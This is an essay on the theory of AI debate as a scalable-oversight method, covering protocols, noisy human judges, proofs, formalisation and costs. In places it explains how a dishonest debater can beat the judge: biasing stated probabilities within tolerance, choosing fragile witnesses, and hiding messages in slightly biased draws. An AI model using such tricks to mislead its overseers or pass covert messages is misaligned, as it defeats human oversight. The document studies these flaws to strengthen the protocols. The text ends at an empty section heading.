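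Doubly-efficient debate gives up the larger classes so that the honest debaters can do their part in polynomial time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes this as accepting "a more limited class of problems", and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses almost the same words. With unlimited debaters, Alice's defeat also establishes a no answer as conclusively as her victory establishes a yes, because whichever side is right can find what it needs to win.

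That conclusion depends entirely on optimal play. The post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* says a training method reaches a complexity class if people have a way of judging that makes every *optimal* model answer correctly. This doesn't mean they could confirm an answer from a model that may not be optimal. One commenter objected that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, nobody can build these optimal players, and arguments about them don't establish that real systems are safe. Another replied that it is still useful to know what would happen at the optimum. Both points seem right to me, but the objection matters more to a judge who has to decide today whether to believe Alice.

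### When the witness is too long to write

NEXP is the class of claims with an exponentially long witness that a checker can verify in exponential time. Such a witness is too long for Alice to hand over or for the judge to read. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, because Alice can answer questions about parts of the witness instead of writing it down.

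They came to the idea after running experiments in which people debated physics questions and dishonest debaters kept shifting the meaning of their words. One question concerned a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that the water spills over. If it includes the air, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase. When challenged, the debater used whichever meaning answered the objection.

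Cross-examination stops this. The opponent asks "ice and air, or only ice?" of a copy of the debater from the moment it made the argument. The copy doesn't know which step the opponent will attack, so it can't choose the meaning that would protect that step, and either answer makes one step of the argument false.

A colouring problem shows how the same device can replace a written witness. Suppose a network has 2^40 points, each labelled with 40 bits, and a short program computes whether any two points are joined. Alice claims that every point can be coloured red, green or blue so that no two joined points have the same colour. Her witness would be a list of 1.1 trillion colours. Instead of asking for the list, the judge lets Bob name two joined points, u and v. One copy of Alice gives the colour of u, and a separate copy gives the colour of v. If the colours match, Bob wins.

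If the claim is true, honest Alice settles on one valid colouring before anyone copies her. All her copies then answer from that colouring, so Bob can never get a match. The copies need to share a colouring because two copies using different valid colourings could give the same colour to joined points.

Now suppose that no valid colouring exists. If every copy gives the same answer to the same question, their answers define a complete colouring, even though nobody has written it down. Some joined pair in it must have matching colours, and Bob names that pair. A single copy given both points could assign them different colours. A copy given only v can't adjust its answer in this way, because it isn't told which of v's neighbours is in the pair.

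Alice's copies might try to avoid being caught by answering at random. For each point, they must still give some colour at least a third of the time. The most frequent colours also form a complete colouring, so some joined pair has the same most frequent colour. Each time Bob asks two fresh copies about that pair, both give this colour with probability at least 1/9. If the rules let him try 40 times and show the judge one match, Alice avoids being caught with probability at most (8/9)^40, or about 0.9 per cent. The repetition poses no risk to an honest Alice, since her copies never produce a match.

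Every other problem in NEXP reduces to a colouring problem of this kind in polynomial time, so a debate that handles these colouring problems reaches the whole class. The judge only has to run the short program once to confirm that u and v are joined, and compare two colours. But Alice must know a consistent colouring of a trillion points, and Bob must know how her copies would answer and search all the joined pairs for a match. Barnes and colleagues assume that Alice and Bob are copies of each other and that each knows everything the other knows.

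They also doubted whether training would make debaters behave as the theory requires. A dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but has to match the answers of its own copies. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are identical, teammates lose unless they make the same move, and no team can coordinate in secret. They thought that the debate game, like this one, has no equilibrium, so training might never settle on a stable way of playing.

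## What happens when human judgements are noisy?

The deterministic protocol fails when people give different answers to the same question. Suppose 75 per cent of people find clauses 12 and 31 of a contract consistent, and Alice has written yes for that pair. If Bob challenges the entry and the judge asks one person, Alice loses a quarter of the time, even though she gave the majority's answer. Bob can often win by finding a question that people disagree on.

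Noise also gives a dishonest Alice too much freedom. Suppose 40 per cent of people approve of a clause, and the checker asks five people and takes the majority. An honest run ends in approval about 32 per cent of the time. If Alice writes the transcript herself, she can record five yeses. Only about 1 per cent of honest runs give that result, but each yes is an answer that many people would give, so Bob can't call any of them a mistake.

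Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have Alice state how likely each answer is instead of choosing one. A random draw then selects the answer.

### The stochastic protocol

Alice first writes down a witness w. She claims that the checker M accepts the pair (x, w) with probability at least 2/3, and Bob disputes this. They then go through M's run together, one step at a time. At step t:

1. Alice states a number p̂_t, her estimate of the probability that M writes a 1 at this step, given the earlier entries that the step depends on. The true probability is p_t.
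2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, which gives z_t.
3. Alice writes a_t = 1 if z_t is at most p̂_t, and a_t = 0 otherwise.
4. Bob either lets the step stand or aborts the debate, claiming that Alice's probability is wrong.

If Bob aborts, the judge repeats the disputed step many times, asking a new person each time, and compares the share of yes answers with p̂_t. Alice loses if the two differ by 1/(4d) or more, and wins otherwise. Here d is 150K rounded up, and K measures how sensitive the checker is to small errors. If Bob never aborts, the judge reads only the last entry, and Alice wins if it is 1.

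In the caffeine example, Alice might leave out a study and state a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in the study. If Bob aborts there, the judge sends the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4, so she is no longer penalised for disagreement that she predicted.

The random draw in step 2 has to be fair even if one debater cheats. If Alice supplies 0.70 and Bob supplies 0.85, the sum is 1.55 and z_t is its fractional part, 0.55. If Alice picks her number uniformly at random and Bob picks his without knowing hers, z_t is uniformly random whatever number Bob picks. The same holds with the roles reversed, so one honest debater is enough. Cross-examination keeps each debater's number secret from the other, because each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a number, and that copy hasn't seen the opposing debater's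 number.

Alice must also state p̂_t before she learns z_t. Otherwise, when z_t fell just above the true probability, she could raise her estimate slightly to turn a 0 into a 1.

Bob sees a_t before he decides whether to abort, so a dishonest Bob may abort whenever the draw is unfavourable to him. This rarely helps, because the judge tests the probability Alice stated and ignores the result of the draw. If Alice said 0.99 and about 99 per cent of people do answer yes, she wins when Bob aborts.

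An honest debater doesn't know p_t exactly either. Both debaters estimate it by simulating many human answers to the question and taking the average.

### Small errors that add up

The judge can only measure probabilities approximately, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors in Alice's estimates. A dishonest Alice can exploit this by shifting every estimate slightly in her favour, but whether this helps her depends on the checker.

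Suppose a checker asks T questions and accepts only if every answer is yes. If each answer is certain to be yes, it always accepts. If the chance of a yes falls to 1 − 1/T on each question, it accepts with probability (1 − 1/T)^T, or about 37 per cent when T is large. With a million questions, the chance of a yes falls by only one in a million on each, which is far too little for the judge to detect but changes the verdict most of the time.

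In the ICML version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the same point by comparing two summaries of a survey of n people. The average answer hardly changes if a few people misreport. The *XOR* of the answers, which is 1 when the number of yeses is odd, flips whenever a single answer changes. If 820 people would all say no, the XOR should be 0, but if each has a 0.1 per cent chance of saying yes by mistake, it is 1 about 40 per cent of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider asking for such a statistic almost meaningless when the answers are noisy.

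They exclude fragile checkers with a *Lipschitz condition*, a limit on how fast an output can change with its inputs. A checker M is *K-Lipschitz* at the oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| ≤ K · max_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

So if the probability of a yes changes by at most e on every question z, the probability that M accepts changes by at most Ke. A checker that puts one question to one person and accepts if the answer is yes has K = 1.

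K never needs to exceed N, the number of questions the checker asks. If M runs once with each oracle and the same random draws determine the answers, each pair of answers differs with probability at most e, so the two runs diverge with probability at most Ne. The checker that requires N yeses comes arbitrarily close to this limit. When everyone agrees, lowering each probability of a yes from 1 to 1 − e reduces its acceptance probability by 1 − (1 − e)^N, which is nearly Ne for small e.

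### The theorem for noisy judgement

Theorem 7.2 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers any problem L in MA^O whose checker M is K-Lipschitz, runs in time T and makes oracle queries of length l. Given a witness w, a debate with cross-examination decides L with completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. The honest debaters run in time O(K² T log T). The judge runs in time O(K² + l log T) and makes O(K²) oracle queries. Theorem 6.2 gives the same bounds when M runs on the input x alone, and Theorem 7.2 follows by running that protocol on (x, w).

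The judge's human labour therefore doesn't grow with T unless K does. The labour grows with the square of K because measuring a probability twice as precisely takes four times as many answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem gives real savings only when K grows more slowly than √T, and they regard a constant K as the most interesting case.

If a debate has a 60 per cent chance of producing the right verdict, repeating it enough times and taking the majority verdict brings that chance as close to 1 as one likes. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, explains that the 3/5 figures in a computer-checked version of the theorem are probabilities of success, and that it only matters that they are above 1/2.

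### Why honest Alice wins at least 3/5 of the time

If x ∈ L and Alice offers a valid witness, M accepts it with probability above 2/3. The proof then bounds how much three things can reduce her chance of winning the debate.

She simulates enough answers that each estimate has at most a 1/(50T) chance of differing from the true probability by more than 1/(8d). Over T steps, all her estimates are within 1/(8d) of the true probabilities with probability at least 49/50.

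The draws follow Alice's estimates instead of the true probabilities. The proof deals with this by working backwards from the last step. When Alice draws a yes with probability p̂_t, the effect is the same as M querying an oracle that returns yes to that question with probability p̂_t. So the proof replaces O with an oracle that differs only on that question, then repeats this for each earlier step. The final oracle, O₁, has probabilities that are all within 1/d of the true ones, and a debate without an abort has the same outcome as running M with O₁. By the Lipschitz condition, this lowers Alice's chance of winning by at most K/d, which is at most 1/150.

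Bob may abort, but if Alice's estimate is accurate, the judge then confirms it with probability above 49/50, so Bob gains from aborting only if Alice was already more than 98 per cent likely to win. To allow for this, the proof compares the debate with a checker M′, which turns one in fifty of M's acceptances into rejections. M′ accepts with probability at most 49/50, so aborting leaves Alice no worse off than she would be under M′.

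Together these losses leave her with a winning probability of at least

(2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)² ≈ 0.634,

which is more than 3/5.

### Why dishonest Alice wins at most 2/5 of the time

Now suppose x ∉ L. Whatever string Alice offers, M accepts it with probability below 1/3. Honest Bob makes his own estimate at every step and aborts if it differs from Alice's by 1/(2d) or more. The outcome depends on how far her stated probability is from the true one.

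- If her error is below 3/(8d), Bob almost always lets the step stand. The debate continues as if M had consulted a slightly different oracle.
- If her error is between 3/(8d) and 3/(4d), Bob may or may not abort. If he does, the judge rejects her with probability above 49/50. If he doesn't, her error is still below 1/d, so the Lipschitz condition limits what she gains.
- If her error is 3/(4d) or more, Bob almost certainly aborts and the judge almost certainly rejects. Her chance of winning from there is below 1/25.

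The backwards replacement of the oracle then works as before, this time with a more lenient checker that accepts one in twenty-five of the runs that M rejects. Its extra acceptances cover Alice's chance of surviving a justified challenge. Bob may also abort by mistake when her error is small, which happens with probability below 1/(50T) at each step and so adds at most 1/50 in all. Alice's total chance of winning is at most

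1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

Bob aborts only at a measured difference of 1/(2d), while the judge's threshold for rejecting Alice is deliberately lower, at 1/(4d). So when Bob aborts, the judge's own sampling error is unlikely to prevent it from rejecting her.

### Two cases that the proof overlooks

The replacement argument assumes that every step is a question to the oracle and that a question asked twice gets the same stated probability both times. The published protocol requires neither, and a dishonest Alice can exploit both omissions.

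Most of M's steps are ordinary logic and involve no human judgement. Take a checker that asks one person one question, copies the answer 1,000 times in a row and outputs the last copy. Its K is 1, so d is 150 and the judge tolerates errors below 1/600. Suppose everyone answers no. Alice reports this correctly as 0, but at each copying step she states a probability of 0.0015 that the 0 becomes a 1. That is below 1/600, so she would win if Bob challenged any of these steps. Once a 1 appears, she copies it faithfully to the end. The last copy is therefore 1 with probability 1 − 0.9985^1000, so she wins with a false claim about 78 per cent of the time.

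The fix has no downside. The judge can compute an ordinary step exactly, so the rules should require Alice to state exactly 0 or 1 there, and Bob should abort if she states any other value. The rules need a tolerance only for steps that put a question to a person.

An example of the other case is a checker that asks a million people a question, asks a second million the same question, and accepts if the first group gives at least 700 more yeses than the second. If opinion is evenly divided, the checker accepts about 16 per cent of the time. Replacing O with any other single oracle affects both groups equally, so K is below 1. But Alice can state a yes probability of 0.5015 throughout the first group and 0.4985 throughout the second. Bob can't win a challenge to any of these numbers, and Alice wins more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

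To prevent this, the definition of K has to allow for oracles that answer the same question with different probabilities at different points in the run. One way to do this is to include the whole record so far in each question, so that no two questions are identical. For many natural checkers, this doesn't change K. If an extra yes can only help Alice, her best strategy is to raise every probability as far as she can, and a single alternative oracle already does that. This applies to checkers that take a majority vote and to checkers that require every clause to pass.

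### The contract with imperfect judges

The contract from the deterministic protocol shows how much a checker's design matters. Its 40 clauses require 820 human judgements, and M accepts only if every one is yes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't work out K for a particular checker, but it is simple to calculate for this one.

Suppose each judgement on a good contract is right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all 820 are yes is then 0.99^820, or about 0.0003. The checker that worked perfectly for deterministic judgement now rejects nearly every good contract. It doesn't satisfy the definition of MA^O, which requires a valid witness to pass with probability above 2/3, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

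M can reduce the noise by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. With five people, the majority is wrong only if at least three of them are, which has a probability of about 0.00001. A good contract then passes all 820 votes with probability about 0.992, while a contract with a contradiction that 99 per cent of people would notice almost never passes. This works only if the votes are independent, and it doesn't help if most people make the same mistake.

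Voting also reduces K. A checker with one vote per question has K = 820, because there may be contracts that everyone approves of. For those contracts, if each approval rate drops by a small amount e, the checker's acceptance probability falls by nearly 820e. A majority of five is much less sensitive to small changes. If the error rate on each question rises from 0 to 1 per cent, the one-vote checker goes from always accepting to almost never accepting, while the five-vote checker's acceptance probability falls by less than 1 per cent.

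| Votes per question | Judgements in a full check | Chance that a good contract passes | Largest K for any contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 820 | 0.0003 | 820 |
| 3 | 2,460 | 0.78 | about 42 |
| 5 | 4,100 | 0.992 | about 23 |
| 15 | 12,300 | above 0.999999 | about 15 |

The last column gives the maximum rate at which M's acceptance probability changes when every approval rate moves by the same small amount. With five votes, this rate is highest for a contract where about 4.4 per cent of people object to each clause and each pair. The checker is then near the boundary between accepting and rejecting, so a small shift in opinion across all 820 questions has a large effect on the acceptance probability.

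With one vote per question, the theorem doesn't reduce the judge's work. The workload is proportional to K², which is 672,400 before applying the constant factor, whereas asking every question once takes only 820 judgements. With five votes per question, K² is about 520 and a full check takes 4,100 judgements. The constant factor is large enough that the debate may still take more judgements than the full check. But K is now roughly proportional to the cube root of the number of questions, so K² grows more slowly than the full check as the contract gets longer.

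The extra votes add no human work to the debate, because Alice and Bob simulate them and the judge asks people about at most one disputed vote. However, adding more votes eventually makes K rise again, because the result of a vote among very many people is sensitive to small changes in opinion when people are almost evenly split.

A checker that decides by majority does better. Suppose M asks 820 questions and accepts if more than half the answers are yes, and suppose 90 per cent of people answer yes to each question. The verdict changes only if the approval rate falls by about 40 percentage points. K is then at most about 1/0.4 = 2.5, even if M asks 80,200 questions. With a margin this clear, the judge's workload doesn't depend on how many questions M asks.

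But a majority vote is the wrong test for a contract, since a contract with one serious contradiction would pass easily. In this theory, the judge saves the most work on checks where no single answer matters much, and many real requirements don't meet that condition.

### Fragile witnesses

In Theorem 7.2, the input to M is the pair (x, w). The parties fix d, which sets the judge's tolerance, before they see w, so the bound K must hold for every string Alice might write. Only her own valid witness matters when x ∈ L, but when x ∉ L she can look for the witness that makes the check most fragile.

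This is a particular danger when the witness is a plan that M carries out, as in the caffeine example. Suppose the designers test M on plans that average the results of many studies, and conclude that K = 1. Alice instead writes a plan that finds a benefit only if 820 separate judgements are all yes. People may see nothing wrong with such a strict plan. If each judgement is yes 99.8 per cent of the time, the plan finds a benefit with probability 0.998^820, or about 19 per cent, so it is not a valid witness.

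Alice now states a probability of 0.9995 instead of 0.998 at every step. Her error is 0.0015, which is within the judge's tolerance of 1/600. Honest Bob, who aborts only at a measured difference of 1/300, will normally accept every step. In the debate, the plan finds a benefit with probability 0.9995^820, or about 66 per cent. Alice has more than tripled her chance of winning without stating any probability that Bob could successfully challenge.

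The example is consistent with the theorem, since K was never 1 for this plan. But it shows that measuring K on typical witnesses, or on those an honest Alice would write, isn't enough. A majority vote has the same problem if Alice can find a witness that divides opinion evenly. For 820 questions at 50 per cent approval, K is about 23 instead of 2.5, and it grows as the square root of the number of questions. K² then grows as fast as the full check, so the theorem's advantage disappears.

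Designers can avoid this by having the checker M draw its pass mark at random between 40 and 60 per cent and accept if the share of yes answers exceeds it. Changing every probability by at most e changes the expected share by at most e, so the chance of exceeding the mark changes by at most e/0.2 = 5e. K is therefore at most 5 for every witness and any number of questions.

A similar method works for the contract. M can draw a single pass mark at random between 30 and 70 per cent, simulate 400 votes on each question, and accept only if the share of votes in favour exceeds the mark on every question. M will still reject a contract if almost everyone rejects one of its clauses, but K is now below 3 for 820 questions, compared with 15 at best in the table. The pass mark smooths the verdict because the outcome depends on how far the lowest share is above or below the mark, and a small shift in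 opinion moves that share only slightly.

A random pass mark can't settle a case where people are divided. If half of them think clauses 12 and 31 are consistent and everyone approves of the rest of the contract, M accepts the contract about half the time. The definition of MA^O excludes such cases. The contract's designers would have to decide what level of agreement they require, and the guarantee would not cover borderline cases.

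### Biases too small to challenge

A small bias may have an effect even if it doesn't change the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies an Alice who estimates every probability honestly, then adds or subtracts a small amount Δ, choosing the sign according to a hidden message. The message may be related to the subject of the debate but isn't part of the claim the judge has to decide. The paper proves that if Δ is below 1/(16d), Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that M accepts, and honest Bob almost never aborts.

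Someone who reads the finished transcript can still learn the message, because the biased draws contain slightly too many ones or slightly too many zeros. In an example from Holland and colleagues, the claim is that a bridge is unsafe, and Alice chooses which accurate evidence to present so that it suggests neglected maintenance is to blame. The verdict on the bridge is right, but the reader also comes to believe that neglect was the cause, which nobody checked.

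The information conveyed grows in proportion to Δ²T until the whole message has been transmitted. For K = 1, the largest bias the theorem covers is 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. The theorem leaves a constant factor open. It also assumes that every answer has at least a 1 per cent chance of going either way, so a transcript made up mostly of logical steps would need to be longer. The threat is therefore remote for a contract with 820 questions, but it could matter for a model that produces very long transcripts or takes part in many debates.

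To remedy this, they propose a second kind of challenge, in which Bob may claim that Alice's errors over the last W steps all lean the same way. The judge then samples each of those steps and averages the differences. Averaging partly cancels random sampling errors but not a constant bias, so the judge can detect a bias about √W times smaller than before. In their analysis, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 3/5 of the time, while an Alice with a persistent bias of at least 1/(d√W) wins at most 1/150 of the time.

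This requires more human judgements, since the judge now has W steps to sample instead of one. Alice can also evade the check by alternating the sign of her bias in an agreed pattern. The average is then close to zero, but a reader who knows the pattern can still recover the message. Holland and colleagues claim only that their check limits the strategy they studied.

In a debate about a witness, Alice has a much simpler channel. If 1,024 different contracts would all satisfy the client, her choice among them can convey 10 bits without shading any probabilities. Holland and colleagues give a similar example, in which a searcher looks for any marked entry in a list. Three quarters of the marked entries lie in one half of the list, and the searcher picks a marked entry at random. Any marked entry is a correct answer, but its position also gives the reader a clue about which half holds more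 of them. The soundness of the debate protects the reader against a false claim about x, but is not meant to limit what else a valid witness reveals.

### The computer-checked proof

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of Theorem 6.2 in Lean 4, mainly to learn Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, so readers don't have to trust the algebra. Irving called the result "a fairly simple theorem" when he announced the code.

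According to its description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* covers only the protocol's correctness. The code measures running time only by counting oracle queries, so it doesn't verify the bounds on the judge's reading time or the debaters' other work. It also defines the Lipschitz condition for a fixed oracle and input, and lets only the alternative oracle vary. This makes the theorem slightly stronger, because it still applies when the checker is fragile on other inputs. For a debate about a witness, the fixed input would be a particular pair (x, w), but the parties would still need a K that covers every w Alice might offer.

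The code differs from the printed protocol in several details. Its constants are different, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the formalised ones if in doubt. An outside source supplies the random numbers, so the formal proof doesn't cover the joint draw by Alice and Bob. In the code that Irving posted, Bob must also accept or reject Alice's probability before the draw, whereas the paper lets him see the result first. Seeing the result gives a dishonest Bob more information, and the paper's proof accounts for this by showing that the judge will probably confirm an accurate estimate whatever the result.

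The posted protocol has no separate program M with its own ordinary steps. Alice, Bob and the judge all receive the whole record so far, and each new bit is drawn with the probability Alice stated. If the oracle's question at each step is also the whole record, then every step counts as an oracle step and no question repeats, so the two cases that the printed proof overlooks can't arise. But K then has to cover errors in ordinary logic as well as in human judgement, and for a long computation it may be much larger than the K of the printed definition. Someone who wants to keep K small would do better to use the printed protocol with exact checks on the ordinary steps.

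## What does a run cost the judge and the debaters?

In a debate about a witness, Alice has to find the witness, run the checker on it, and write out the transcript. Bob has to search the transcript for an error. The judge has to settle Bob's objection, with human help if the disputed step requires it.

For the 40-clause contract with deterministic judgement, Alice predicts 820 answers and writes 1,639 entries. Bob predicts the same 820 answers, and the judge asks one person at most one question. Many copies of Bob can check different parts of the transcript at once, because he wins by naming any entry that doesn't follow from the entries before it, even if those are wrong too. Alice may have to work in order, because a later step of the checker can depend on an earlier result.

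Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bounds cover everything except the search for w. In these bounds, T is the checker's running time, S is its memory, l is the length of a question to the oracle, and K is the checker's sensitivity to small errors.

| Theorem | Setting | Each honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's oracle questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Deterministic, no witness, no cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
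| 5.3 | Deterministic, no witness | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| 7.1 | Deterministic, with a witness | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| 6.2 | Noisy, no witness | O(K² T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |
| 7.2 | Noisy, with a witness | O(K² T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

For Theorem 7.1, the table gives the bound that the proof supports instead of the printed O(T).

The bounds with a witness match the bounds without one, except that T is the time needed to check the witness w rather than the time needed to work out the answer.

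The judge's time in the noisy theorems also understates the human work. Each answer from the oracle counts as one step in the model, but every person who answers has to read the question first. If the question is two clauses of a contract, O(K²) people read both clauses, so the total human reading grows with K² times l.

### What the constants come to

The O notation hides constants, and in the noisy protocol they are enormous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d to 150K, rounded up, and have the judge draw 192 d² ln 100 samples when Bob objects. With K = 1, d is 150 and the number of samples is

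192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million.

At one minute each, 19.9 million human judgements would take about 332,000 hours, or 166 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. Even for a checker with K = 1, an objection therefore saves human judgements only if a full check needs more than 19.9 million. Objections compare even less favourably with full checks when K is larger, as three checkers from the discussion of noisy judgement show.

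| Checker | K | Judgements in a full check | Judgements after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 820 questions, share of yes answers against a random mark between 40 and 60 per cent | at most 5 | 820 | 497 million |
| Contract, five votes per question | about 23 | 4,100 | 10.5 billion |
| Contract, 400 votes per question and a random mark between 30 and 70 per cent | below 3 | 328,000 | 179 million |

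The judge needs so many samples because it has to measure a probability very precisely. With K = 1, the judge rejects Alice if her stated probability is off by 1/600 or more, and her honest estimate may be off by up to 1/1,200. The judge's measurement must therefore be accurate to within the remaining 1/1,200, and the proof requires this with probability above 49/50. The proof uses a Chernoff bound, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from its expected value. In the form that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, the chance that the average of N samples misses the true probability by s or more is below 2e^(−s²N/3). Setting s to 1/(8d) and this bound to 1/50 gives their number of samples.

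Hoeffding's inequality gives a sharper bound on the same chance, 2e^(−2s²N), so about 3.3 million samples are enough, a sixth as many. The usual normal approximation gives about 1.9 million when people are evenly divided and 77,000 when 99 per cent of them agree.

The factor of 150 can also be reduced if the checker is more accurate. It limits the effect of small errors on the verdict to 1/150, because the definition of MA^O allows the checker to be wrong almost a third of the time. If the checker instead accepts a valid witness at least 99 per cent of the time and accepts any witness for a false claim at most 1 per cent of the time, the protocol can tolerate small errors that shift the verdict by as much as 1/5, so d can be 5K. Repeating the proof with this value gives an honest Alice at least a 75 per cent chance of winning with a true claim, and a dishonest Alice at most a 27 per cent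 chance with a false one. With K = 1 and Hoeffding's inequality, the judge needs about 3,700 samples.

For the contract with 400 votes and a random pass mark, the same changes cut the number of judgements from 179 million to about 33,000. This is a tenth of the checker's full 328,000, but eight times as many as the five-vote check. The saving also requires contracts to be clearly good or clearly bad, so the designers must leave out more borderline cases than the original definition does.

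These figures are for the printed protocol. The Lean version has different constants, and Irving explains that its code counts each player's oracle queries separately, so the judge's questions and the debaters' predictions aren't added together.

### The debaters' simulated judgements

Alice and Bob need more samples than the judge, because one bad estimate at any of the T steps could ruin the debate. Each draws 192 d² ln(100T) samples at every step. The factor T inside the logarithm keeps the chance of a bad estimate anywhere in the run below 1/50.

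With K = 1 and a million steps, this comes to about 79.6 million samples per step. If every step consults the oracle, each debater simulates about 80 trillion human judgements in one debate. Ordinary logical steps need no simulated judgements, since the debaters can compute them exactly.

A language model might avoid this by stating a probability directly instead of simulating millions of answers and counting the yeses. It would then need only one prediction per question, so a million-step check would take a million predictions. But the proof relies on sampling to guarantee that an honest debater is accurate. Without sampling, something else would have to ensure that the model's stated probability is within 1/1,200 of the true one.

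### Objections that cost Bob nothing

The judge needs human answers only when Bob objects to a step that consults the oracle. Such an objection requires the 19.9 million judgements, so the average number per debate depends on how often Bob objects.

The published rules give Bob an incentive to object even when Alice's estimate is accurate. Once the last human judgement is in the transcript, he can work out the verdict. If Alice is about to win, he is certain to lose unless he objects, and the judge's sampling error gives him up to a 1 in 50 chance of winning if he objects to an accurate estimate. A Bob trained only to win would learn to object in nearly every debate that he was about to lose.

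A small penalty for a failed objection removes Bob's incentive to object pointlessly. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, a penalty of 0.03 is enough, since he would incur it at least 49 times for each time he gained 1. If Bob sees a large error, he still has good reason to object, because he will almost certainly win. The problem is milder in the deterministic protocol, where a pointless objection uses at most one human judgement.

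### Raising 3/5 to 99 per cent

To improve on the 3/5 in the noisy theorems, the parties can run the debate an odd number of times, m, and take the majority verdict. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority is wrong with probability at most

e^(−2m(3/5 − 1/2)²) = e^(−m/50).

This bound falls to 1 per cent when m reaches 50 ln 100, or about 230.3, so 231 runs are enough. The inequality overestimates the number of runs needed, and the binomial distribution shows that about 130 are enough.

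Repetition works even if a dishonest Alice learns from earlier runs or offers a new witness each time, because her chance of winning each run is at most 2/5 whatever her witness, her strategy or the earlier results. The deterministic protocol needs no repetition because its honest side always wins.

If Bob objects in all 231 runs and K = 1, the judge needs 231 × 19.9 million judgements, or about 4.6 billion. With the 99 per cent margin checker, debates reach the right verdict at least 73 per cent of the time, so 44 runs bring the error below 1 per cent. At 3,700 judgements each, those runs need about 162,000 judgements in total. It is therefore much more efficient to design a checker with a clear margin than to repeat a debate about an uncertain one.

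### How little can the judge read?

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the judge's work by the number of bits the judge reads. Two debaters with unlimited computing power see the n-bit input x of a yes-or-no function f, argue for opposite values of f(x), and take turns writing messages. The judge may read bits of x and of the messages, choosing each one based on the bits already read. The *debate query complexity* of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits ℓ the judge must read for the honest debater to always be able to force the right verdict. The messages can be any length.

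If a circuit with s two-input gates computes f, then

DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3.

The proof applies the written-transcript protocol to the circuit. Alice writes the value of every gate, Bob accepts her record or points to a gate, and the judge reads that gate's number and three values. The honest side wins for the same reason as before.

They also prove a bound that depends on the circuit's depth, the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. The debaters start at the output and walk down to a single input bit. At an AND gate, the debater who says the gate gives 0 points to an input they say is 0. At an OR gate, the debater who says the gate gives 1 points to an input they say is 1. The judge follows their path and looks up the bit at the end, reading at most depth + 1 bits in total. For a circuit of depth n and size n², this is n + 1 bits, compared with about 2 log₂ n +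 3 for the written record. But the debaters write only one bit for each level instead of one for each gate, so a shallow circuit lets Alice avoid the long transcript.

If f depends on all n of its input bits, no method can reduce the number of bits the judge reads much below log₂ n. A judge who reads ℓ bits has at most 2^ℓ − 1 places to look across all possible debates, because each bit has two possible values and so leads to at most two next places. Those places must include every bit of x, or the judge would miss a change that reverses the answer. With 20 lookups there are at most 1,048,575 places, just enough for an input of a million bits.

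Letting the judge toss coins hardly reduces the number of lookups needed. For each position i, Brown-Cohen and colleagues take two inputs that differ only in bit i but have opposite answers. Each debater argues honestly for the input on which it is right, which produces one set of messages that fits both inputs. A judge who doesn't read bit i can't tell the two inputs apart, and so is wrong about one of them. However the coins land, a judge who makes fewer than log₂ n − 3 lookups misses bit i for at least seven eighths of the positions, and so is wrong on at least 7/16 of these inputs. That exceeds the 1/3 error that they allow a randomised judge.

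### From circuits to whole debates

Debaters can also use a written record to compute the verdict of another debate. The *cross-examination lemma* applies to any debate for f whose judge's rules fit in a circuit of m gates. The debaters first hold the original debate. Alice then writes the value of every gate in the judge's circuit, Bob points to an error, and a new judge checks that gate. So DQC(f) ≤ log₂ m + 3, even if the original judge had to read everything.

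This gives one half of the equality between PSPACE/poly and the problems with DQC(f) = O(log n). Every problem in PSPACE has a debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge, whose circuit has polynomial size. The logarithm of a polynomial in n is O(log n), and adding advice that depends only on n doesn't change this bound.

For the other half, suppose a judge reads only a log₂ n bits, for some constant a. The judge might then look in fewer than n^a places. The debaters can skip every round that contains none of these places, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. A polynomial-size table can list where the judge looks after each possible series of answers, and what verdict follows. With this table as advice, an ordinary polynomial-time judge can decide the shortened debate, so the problem is in PSPACE/poly.

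The number of queries that Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method needs depends on the judge's circuit. For an input of a million bits, the bound is about 43 bits if the circuit has n² gates and about 63 if it has n³. Both are tiny compared with a million. However, their conclusion that verification needs only around 20 queries, whatever the complexity of the problem, is too strong, because 20 is roughly the lower bound. A problem outside PSPACE/poly needs more than O(log n) bits.

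They also show why nobody is likely to prove soon that a specific problem needs many more than log₂ n bits. If a problem in NP had a DQC of at least log₂ n + 6, then by the bound log₂ s + 3, its circuits would need at least 8n gates. The best lower bound they cite for an explicit problem is about 5n gates, so proving such a DQC bound would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

### What a witness saves

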